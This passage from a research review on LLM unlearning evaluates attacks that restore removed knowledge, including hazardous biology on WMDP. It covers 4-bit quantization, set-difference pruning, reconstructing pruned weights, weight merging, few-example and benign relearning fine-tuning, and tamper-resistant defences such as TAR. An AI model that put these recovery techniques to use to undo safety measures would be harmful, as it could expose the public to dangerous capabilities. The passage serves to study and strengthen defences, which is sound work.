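Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with two sets of text to forget. The first is a set of BBC news articles from after August 2023, on which the benchmark's creators trained Llama-2-7B. The second is the Harry Potter series, on which they trained ICLM-7B, a model whose pretraining data did not include the books. For comparison, MUSE provides models that were never trained on the text to forget.

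The study tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. The table gives the Harry Potter results for the four versions that use the retain set. The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the true text when the model continues a passage or answers a question.

| Model | Passages, 16-bit | Passages, 8-bit | Passages, 4-bit | Questions, 16-bit | Questions, 8-bit | Questions, 4-bit |
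|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 28.9 | – | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 34.2 |

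At 8 bits the models stayed unlearned. At 4 bits, three of the four could again reproduce long stretches of the books, and all four answered questions nearly as well as the original model did at 4 bits. Scores on material the models were supposed to keep also rose for three of the four, but fell from 58.6 to 53.2 for NPO with retain training. Gradient ascent with the drift penalty rose from 33.7 to 51.3, while the original model fell from 66.9 to 50.5. Quantization normally damages a model, so a higher score suggests that it also undid the side effects of unlearning.

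Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after 4-bit rounding, across both sets of text. The 83% seems to be relative to the original model at 4 bits, which has itself lost some knowledge. For gradient ascent with the drift penalty, for instance, they report 89% after rounding, which matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score of 75.6 divided by the original's 85.3. Relative to the original at full precision, the figure would be 76%. A model that never saw the books also scores well above zero. But even if its 4-bit scores are used as the baseline, the rounded model unlearned with this method was more than 80% of the way from that baseline to the 4-bit original on both measures.

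After rounding, the model unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain term still scored zero on the material to forget, but only because the unlearning had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material to keep. The 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding on the news articles. The sample text is usually general material such as Wikipedia, so it is unlikely to have supplied the missing knowledge.

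Bucket width does not fully explain when rounding restores removed knowledge. By Mishra and Mehreen's measure, 99% of the weights stay in the same bucket at 8 bits too, yet 8-bit rounding restored almost none of that knowledge. The measure may overstate this percentage because it uses one range for a whole matrix, while quantization methods can set a separate range for each small block of weights, which makes the buckets narrower.

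It is also puzzling that 4-bit rounding mostly preserved what the models had learned from the books but mostly reversed the unlearning, because both training on the books and unlearning used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and five passes. Perhaps the retain term stops unlearning from moving the weights as far in total, but only a comparison of the two weight changes could show this.

Hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, while the MUSE models learned their texts in a short round of fine-tuning. A smaller test in the same study is closer to the hazardous case because it used RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about 200 famous people. The original model scored 76.4 on questions about them. Quantizing the unlearned models to 4 bits recovered part of the lost knowledge, raising the score from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent but only from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO.

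Two studies found opposite effects of quantization on models unlearned with RMU. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised their model's score on Harry Potter passages from 14.2 to 50.5. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, found that it lowered their model's score from 11.1 to 8.4. The first model was already broken, scoring zero on the material it was supposed to retain, while the second scored 60.8 on it. Different training settings could explain both results. Neither study used WMDP-Bio, so it is unclear how much hazardous biology knowledge a user would restore by quantizing an RMU model.

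Even with these gaps, 4-bit rounding is a serious problem for a claim of removal. An attacker needs no forget set, original model or skill beyond running a common tool. Users who only want a smaller model may restore the knowledge by accident. Many people will run the 4-bit version, which a developer who tests only the 16-bit version has not checked.

### Unlearning methods meant to survive rounding

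The obvious remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, does this with a learning rate ten times higher than their standard one. To limit the damage, SURE first measures how strongly the forget loss depends on each component of the model, such as an attention head, and then updates only the top 1% to 10% of components.

SURE largely stopped 4-bit models from reproducing Harry Potter. Adding it to NPO with retain training reduced the 4-bit model's passage score from 66.0 to 0.0. It worked less well on questions, where one of the four methods did slightly worse with SURE (36.9) than without it (34.2). SURE also had large side effects. Adding it to gradient ascent with retain training reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on trivia questions from 6.7 to 0. The researchers describe the method as highly sensitive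 to its settings.

Mishra and Mehreen instead try to force a gap between the outputs of the two models. On each forget-set example, the original model and the model in training both give every possible token a score. Let $d_k$ be the size of the difference between their scores for token $k$, and let $m$ be the smallest acceptable gap. The extra loss is the average over all tokens of

$$\max(0,\ m-d_k)$$

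The loss reaches zero once every score has moved by at least $m$. This is meant to make weights cross bucket edges, but it does not guarantee that they will, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. The researchers also set $m$ to 0.5 instead of calculating it from the bucket width.

The results in *QUAIL* do not support its abstract's claim that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits. On the news articles, gradient difference without the extra loss scored 24.4 for reproducing passages after 4-bit rounding. The ten versions with that loss scored between 24.2 and 37.0, and the original model scored 36.2. On a second dataset, of tweets labelled true or false, the unlearned models scored slightly higher than the original on the main measure of memorisation, so there was little forgetting to preserve.

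Di Gennaro and colleagues have more convincing results, although they designed their method, MASC, mainly for speed. At each position in the forget text, MASC compares the score of the true next token with the combined scores of the model's most likely alternatives. It lowers the true token's score only where that token still dominates, and training stops once the true token dominates at few enough positions. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

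On the news articles, 4-bit rounding raised MASC's passage score from 1.1 to 5.8 and its question score from 19.4 to 28.8. A model that never trained on the articles scored 35.4 on the same questions at 4 bits, so the increase is not clear evidence that hidden knowledge came back. On the Harry Potter books, MASC's passage score stayed at 0.9 and its question score fell. A popular variant of NPO rose from 0 to 71.3 on the same passages.

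MASC succeeded, but on the news articles it lowered the model's full-precision score on material to keep from 54.9 to 23.1. Di Gennaro and colleagues list only forgetting scores for the 4-bit models, so the effect of rounding on the rest of the model's knowledge is unclear. MASC also trains its edit as a LoRA correction. If that correction stayed at full precision while the rest of the model was rounded to 4 bits, the edit would survive only because it was never rounded. A user who received the correction as a separate file could also leave it out.

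### Pruning as an attack

Pruning usually removes weights that contribute little, to make a model smaller or faster. An attacker can instead try to remove the weights that suppress the forgotten knowledge. Łucki and colleagues did this with set-difference pruning, which some of them had helped to develop in earlier work on safety training. The method scores each weight by estimating how much the model's loss would change without it. They scored the weights on both the WMDP forget set and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then deleted those that mattered for the first but not the second.

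Deleting 0.9% of the weights in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, to 56.5%. Deleting 2.0% of the weights in the NPO model raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.5% to 40.4%, and deleting 2.4% in the model with refusal training raised it from 27.9% to 50.4%.

In principle, the choice of which weights to delete can carry information, as a soft prompt can, because there are vastly many ways to select 63 million weights out of 7 billion. But Łucki and colleagues chose the weights with a fixed scoring rule and did not search for a selection that produced correct answers. It is therefore more likely that pruning disabled the suppression of biology knowledge than that it supplied the knowledge.

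It is harder to judge how much biology knowledge pruning restored, because models can score about 50% on WMDP-Bio from the answer options alone. After pruning, the RMU model scores 54.0%, only slightly above that level, and the NPO model scores 40.4%, below it. Direction ablation had already restored the RMU model to 64.7%, so pruning adds little to the evidence against RMU. Pruning does show that an attacker can make a lasting change to a very small part of the model and leave most other abilities intact.

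### Traces that pruning leaves behind

Developers can also use pruning as an unlearning method, by setting the weights that seem to hold a concept to zero. Anyone with the file can then see from the zeros which weights were pruned. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed concepts from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 with an existing method called ConceptPrune, then used the positions of the zeros to restore them.

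They first tested which property of the missing weights matters more, the sign (positive or negative) or the size. Correct signs with random sizes restored much more than correct sizes with random signs. The attack therefore concentrates on the signs:

1. It treats the zeros as gaps in each weight matrix and estimates them from the remaining entries, assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the matrix.
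2. It keeps the signs of the largest estimates, which are the most likely to be right, and leaves the other gaps at zero.
3. It gives each restored weight the largest size found among the remaining weights of the same neuron.

More than 70% of the estimated signs were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers removed twelve kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check whether the model could still draw them. Average accuracy was 93% before pruning, 8% after it and 54% after the attack, which took seven minutes and required no images or training. Accuracy after the attack ranged from 26% for French horns to 80% for starfish.

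Rounding the pruned models to 4 bits brought the average to only 12%. This fits the bucket explanation, because setting a weight to zero can change it much more than the small adjustments made in fine-tuning.

One suggested defence is to replace the pruned weights with random noise instead of zeros. The noise has to be strong enough to blend in with the other weights but not so strong that it harms the model. This hides the pruned weights only from an attacker who doesn't have the original model. An attacker who does can find every changed weight by subtraction, but has no reason to, because the original still contains the removed knowledge.

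It is unclear how well the attack would carry over to language models, because the researchers removed single visual concepts, and knowledge of a scientific field may be spread much more widely. But the study shows that the weights left after deletion can be enough to reconstruct some of the information the deleted weights held.

### Task vectors and merging

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task and its weights before, $\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0$. Adding it to a model can give the model an ability, and subtracting it can take the ability away. To unlearn a subject this way, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the copy gets better at the subject, and then subtracts the result from the original:

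$$\theta=\theta_0-\lambda\tau$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, found that the result depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the copy. In their tests on image models, accuracy on the forget set varied by up to 15 percentage points. They therefore fine-tune 10 to 30 copies with different settings and subtract only changes that have the same sign in every copy. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, avoid fine-tuning separate copies by estimating, layer by layer, which part of the model's existing fine-tuning came from the forget set. They tested this mainly on image classifiers, with a preliminary study on Llama-3.2-3B. In their quantization study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that methods like subtraction may not be vulnerable to rounding, but say these methods generally unlearn less well.

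Subtraction is easy to reverse. Anyone who has $\tau$ and $\lambda$ can add $\lambda\tau$ back and get exactly $\theta_0$. Someone who has the original model can also average the two sets of weights:

$$\tfrac12(\theta_0-\lambda\tau)+\tfrac12\theta_0=\theta_0-\tfrac12\lambda\tau$$

This leaves half of the unlearning in place. Merging with a related model has a similar effect. Suppose another group fine-tuned the same original for programming, which changed its weights to $\theta_0+\rho$. Averaging that model with the unlearned one gives

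$$\theta_0+\tfrac12\rho-\tfrac12\lambda\tau$$

which has half of the programming training and half of the unlearning. The same arithmetic applies to RMU, NPO or any other method that edits weights, with the total edit in place of $-\lambda\tau$. But a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so halving the edit could restore nearly all of the knowledge or almost none of it.

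An attacker who can do any of this already has access to the knowledge in another form. Calculating $\tau$ requires the original model and the forget texts, and averaging requires the original or a related model that still has the knowledge. The attacker could also fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget texts, but that would be a relearning attack.

Merging would be most useful to an attacker if the unlearned model were better than the original in other ways. A developer might take an older public model, train it to reason better, remove its hazardous knowledge and publish the result. An attacker might then want both the new reasoning and the old knowledge. Plain averaging would weaken both changes equally, so the attacker would need to estimate the unlearning edit separately. Xiang and colleagues did something similar with activations. They made a model unlearn one set of authors and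 used the resulting change to recover knowledge of another set.

These predictions come from arithmetic and need testing on language models. In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues list merging, pruning and quantization among the changes known to weaken models' safety. They write that researchers have not yet studied these threats adversarially alongside tamper-resistant methods. A method that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning could therefore still fail if an attacker averages the protected model's weights with another model's.

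### When the original model is already public

If the original model is public, an attacker can download it. The public RMU model, for example, is a modified version of Zephyr-7B-β, which was already available. Someone who wants Zephyr's knowledge of hazardous biology has no reason to prune the RMU version or search for its ablation directions. Łucki and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has the original or can produce an equivalent. This is reasonable in a study of whether unlearning removes knowledge, but it means we can learn little from some of their attacks about how hard it is to get that knowledge from a model whose original is private.

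Unlearning can therefore protect a published model only if every earlier version with the same knowledge stays private, including the base model and any checkpoints saved during training. If the original is already public, releasing an unlearned update may reduce accidental misuse by people who switch to it, but anyone who wants the removed knowledge can keep using the original.

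## Fine-tuning tests that separate hidden from removed knowledge

Fine-tuning is the obvious attack on an unlearned model for someone who holds the weights, and it often brings the missing knowledge back. But if the fine-tuning text contains the answers, the model may have learned them from that text rather than recovered them.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took small language models trained to label names in text and deleted the half of their neurons most associated with place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the labelling score fell from 0.94 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two passes of retraining brought it back above 0.91. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to similar words. But the retraining used the same labelling task, so we cannot determine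 from this study how much of the skill survived the deletion and how much the model relearned.

One remedy is to compare the unlearned model's relearning speed with the learning speed of a model that never saw the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned models on an even mix of forget and retain data until they predicted the forget data as well as an unfiltered model. An RMU model reached that level within 50 steps, or 13 million forget-set tokens. A model trained from the start on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. This sevenfold difference is good evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in place. However, the comparison requires training a second model from scratch, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. Keeping the answers out of the fine-tuning data is an alternative that takes less compute.

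### Ten examples without the answers

Łucki and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune their three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 examples. The examples came from the forget set, Wikipedia articles, or the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the hazardous topics. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
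|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

For RMU, fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised accuracy by 32 points, or about 400 more correct answers. Ten texts on other parts of biology can hardly contain 400 answers, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. The MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully, although that many biology texts are more likely to include relevant information.

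The NPO result is less clear because 52.7% is close to what models can score from the answer options alone. But NPO held up slightly better than refusal training, while RMU was easier to undo.

### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more fine-tuning without giving away the answers. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another and split them at random into a training set $T$ and a validation set $V$. The developer unlearns all of them. The attacker then gets the weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. A developer looking for the best unlearning method $U^*$ has to solve

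$$U^*=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $U_{T\cup V}$ unlearns both sets, and $A_T$ is an attack that may use $T$. The attacker chooses $A_T$ to maximize accuracy on $V$, and the developer wants that accuracy, averaged over random splits, to be as low as possible.

The attack fine-tunes the model on $T$. If unlearning hid both sets of facts in the same way, training the model to state the facts in $T$ again should also expose those in $V$. Since the facts are independent, fine-tuning on $T$ cannot teach the model the facts in $V$. High accuracy on $V$ therefore means that the weights still held the information, which connects the test to the mutual-information definition of removal.

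They used four datasets:

- *Years* asks when major events of the 20th century happened, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
- *MMLU* groups that test's subjects into ten categories with little in common, of which four serve as $T$, one as $V$ and five as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after aggressive filtering of near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
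- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model first has to learn through fine-tuning.

In each case $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The main model was Llama-3-8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on sentences that state each of a question's wrong answers as fact. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions. For the main results they chose unlearning strengths that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They scored each attack by its recovery rate:

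$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}$$

Both models get the same training, so practice with the question format should help both. On the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

This formula does not subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. That is 79% of the way from chance to the original score, so fine-tuning would still have recovered most of the knowledge. *Years* is probably the cleanest of the three datasets, because its options are four nearby years and a model cannot gain by favouring the longest answer. On WMDP-Deduped, training on 628 questions might also teach a model to exploit that kind of shortcut.

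When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, training on $T$ still restored high accuracy on *Years*. RMU had badly damaged the model without removing the facts, which suggests that the retain term was not what held unlearning back.

They also built a harder case, in which the model had to suppress some facts and keep others of exactly the same kind. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. The suppressed birthdays were certain to still be in the weights, because the second stage left the first half unchanged. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the rest. Training on $T$ quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%.

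### Why invented facts give a rosier picture

Ordinary unlearning worked much better on *Random Birthdays*. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after training on $T$, which would be a recovery rate of about 32% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly. So these two methods may have removed nearly everything that this attack could find.

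The result depended on whether the data contained duplicate names. In an earlier version of the study, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the attack no longer recovered the information.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to undo. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that process both images and text. An unlearning method that works like fine-tuning in reverse can remove isolated new facts, but facts from pretraining are more entangled with the model's other knowledge. The study compared real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. In both comparisons, the facts added by fine-tuning disappeared much faster during unlearning.

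Models learn hazardous biology in pretraining, so success on benchmarks such as TOFU, where models learn facts about invented authors in fine-tuning, is weak evidence that a method would remove it. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained knowledge, though they used only one dataset of invented facts. Invented facts can also survive unlearning, as several attacks on TOFU have shown.

### Benign relearning

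An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked how little training data an attacker needs to recover them. Their attack, which they call "benign relearning", fine-tunes the model on harmless text that is related to the forgotten material but does not answer the test questions.

For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the general subjects, and had a GPT model write background paragraphs from them. They then asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In a separate test with unlearning by LoRA, the original Zephyr scored 5.92. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO scored between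 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised their scores to between 5.08 and 5.2.

Without answer options, a model can't use the shortcuts that the multiple-choice version allows. But the grades partly reflect fluency and relevance. These methods had left the models writing gibberish, so a model that recovers the ability to write sentences will get better grades even if some of its facts are wrong.

Hu and colleagues ran a more precise test using Harry Potter. They trained Llama-2-7B on the novels and related text, trained it to unlearn that text, and then fine-tuned it on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". After light unlearning, the model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests. The attack worked less well after heavier unlearning.

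They explain this with a toy experiment in which they trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names containing the recurring pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the beginning of each list, ending at "Anthony". If the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model again followed "Anthony" with "Mark" in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made each name unlikely at its position but had left the link between the names, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

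Text on the same topic seemed to work best, and BLUR, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, appeared to confirm this. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in BLUR's comparison. BLUR trained for one pass through each set of texts, but the sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of training steps for each set and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

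They argue that sentence form matters more. In TOFU, they made a model forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. Fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors restored little, even though those questions contained the names. Fine-tuning on full-name questions about different authors restored much more. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, the full-name questions restored the forgotten names within a few updates, while the other questions restored none.

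The reason seems to be that unlearning suppressed the part of each answer that was easiest to suppress. TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases more than that of the names. Once fine-tuning restores the phrase, the model completes it with the name.

Yoon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning. When they unlearned with gradient ascent, the attack that had worked before no longer recovered the names, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. This improvement takes little effort, but their attack used questions in the original form, which now resembled the unlearned questions much less, and an attacker could vary the form too.

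### Neurons that mask knowledge

All of this would make sense if unlearning adds something that blocks the knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself alone. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such additions inside the network. They estimate the influence of each neuron $i$ on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and the derivative measures how the probability of the answer changes with it. A positive value means that the neuron pushes the model towards the answer, and a negative value means that it pushes away. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences. For most of the methods they tested, the larger change was growth in the negative ones. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". These appear mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism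 that determine which earlier words the model draws on.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also supports this, using very small networks. It erased a concept, fine-tuned the networks on unrelated data, and compared how the two steps moved the weights. Fine-tuning moved them almost entirely along the same line as the erasure had, which suggests that it mostly reversed the erasure.

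Yang and colleagues' remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the gradient difference method. At each training step, the penalty discourages changes in the influence of neurons that already make the answer less likely, so training has to weaken the neurons that make it more likely. They tested SSIUU on questions about celebrities, which models can answer from pretraining. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on questions that it was trained to forget and that were not in the attacker's training data.

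| Accuracy after fine-tuning on (%) | 10% of the forget set | 30% of the forget set | 1,000 ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

Every method starts at zero because the researchers counted only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. Each question has three options, so a model that forgot everything and guessed afresh would score 33%. No figure in the last column exceeds 33%, so those figures are not clear evidence that ordinary instructions restored anything. In the other columns, gradient difference and RMU score well above chance. SSIUU scores well below it, which shows that the model kept giving the same wrong answers but does not show that the right ones are gone.

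Measurements inside the model support SSIUU better. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right answer and one wrong answer at each layer. After gradient difference, the right answer had the higher probability only about 20% of the time at some layers, when chance is 50%. A bias this consistent shows that the model still has the information, and an attacker could recover it by picking the answer with the lower probability. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%. The gain was smaller on TOFU, where training on a tenth of the forget set raised SSIUU's score from 17.8 to 31.8, compared with 19.3 to 45.4 for gradient difference.

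*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) connects reversibility to collateral damage. It reports 50 unlearning experiments, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Forgetting that occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. That threshold is far stricter than the 5% loss of accuracy that Deeb and Roger allowed, so both sets of results can be right.

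### K-FADE and edits that a provider can re-apply

K-FADE also tries to forget with little collateral damage. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, change the weights in a few large steps of the form

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\eta\,G^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

Raising $\mathcal{L}_F$ makes the forget text less probable, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The matrix $G$ describes how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions that would disturb those outputs and stretches it in directions that would not. For a model with billions of parameters, $G$ is too large to store, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

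Eight such steps reduced Zephyr's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, K-FADE changed the model's outputs just over half as much as RMU did.

K-FADE did not withstand fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues trained all the weights of the unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight texts per step, and nearly all of the WMDP-Bio accuracy returned. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia articles better than RMU and another recent method, but not training on harmless virology and biology papers. McKinney and colleagues state that K-FADE is not an effective defence if attackers have the weights.

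What K-FADE does offer is an edit that can be used again. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the provider can compute

$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

which adds the original unlearning edit to the customer's version. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy again even after training on part of the forget set, and it worked better than re-applying the edits of the other methods. A company with a fine-tuning service could do this cheaply after every job. Someone who has downloaded the weights will just leave the last step out.

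### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack shows only that the particular attack does not work, and small differences between attacks can greatly change the result. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that tries to forget everything outside a chosen domain. Fine-tuning on just 400 ordinary instruction examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40%, and the paper concludes that the capabilities were suppressed rather than fully erased. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested variants of RMU and found that fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not restore the knowledge, but a small number of related examples restored all of it. Fine-tuning on biology even restored forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity.

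How much knowledge a test recovers also depends on how researchers measure it. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences on the same subjects. In another of their tests, the attack got worse after 40 steps, so checking only at the end of a long run would have underestimated it. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked after each pass and kept the best result. Even so, they say their test could miss facts that are each hidden in a separate place, because uncovering some would not uncover the others.

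*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a case where a fine-tuning attack failed to recover a secret that the model still held. After an edit to suppress the memorised secret, 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text left its probability below 0.3%, much as in a randomly initialised network. But one step of training on the secret itself brought it back, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, had detected the memorised material perfectly throughout.

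## Training models to resist tampering, and what independent tests found

Ordinary unlearning changes how a model behaves at release, but fine-tuning often reverses the change. In tamper-resistant training, the developer looks for weights that work well at release but respond badly to a later attack. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for BERT-style models, an earlier kind of language model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen such defences and found two main strategies. Some defences try to stop the attacker from making progress, and others let the attack proceed but make it ruin the model's general abilities.

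The defences also differ in what they protect. A few try to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach after unlearning, and researchers test these with the WMDP benchmark. Most try to keep the model refusing harmful requests, and are tested by counting how often it complies after an attack. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so the attacker only has to stop it refusing. Whether a refusal defence succeeds or fails is therefore poor evidence about whether a similar method could protect removed knowledge.

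### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known defence that targets knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built it in two stages. They first unlearn the hazardous subject with a method they call random mapping, which assigns a random vector to each token and trains the model's activations on forget-set text to point along these vectors. They then repeat the following loop 750 times:

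1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how far the attack has got, using a tamper-resistance loss.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights, and throw the copy away.

The whole objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

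Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights the simulated attacker ends up with, averaged over several kinds of attack. The retain term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how each starting weight affects all 64 steps, which takes far too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, $\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+d$, and uses the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the starting weights.

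The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option of maximising the attacker's own prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which it fell again. Maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the attacked model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, worked better and hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. In one 1,000-step test attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than one in 1,000 for the correct next token.

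The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the current version of the paper. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to biosecurity. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

| Accuracy (%) | General knowledge | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
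| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The rehearsal clearly protected against the attacks in a way that unlearning alone did not. After the attacks, TAR averaged 27.1% on the chemistry part of WMDP and 28.6% on the cybersecurity part. But the method also lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points, depending on the subject removed, which is a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

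When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also does badly on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but acknowledge that it could also hurt an ordinary user whose fine-tuning data happens to include some forget-set material. Fine-tuning on economics texts, however, raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

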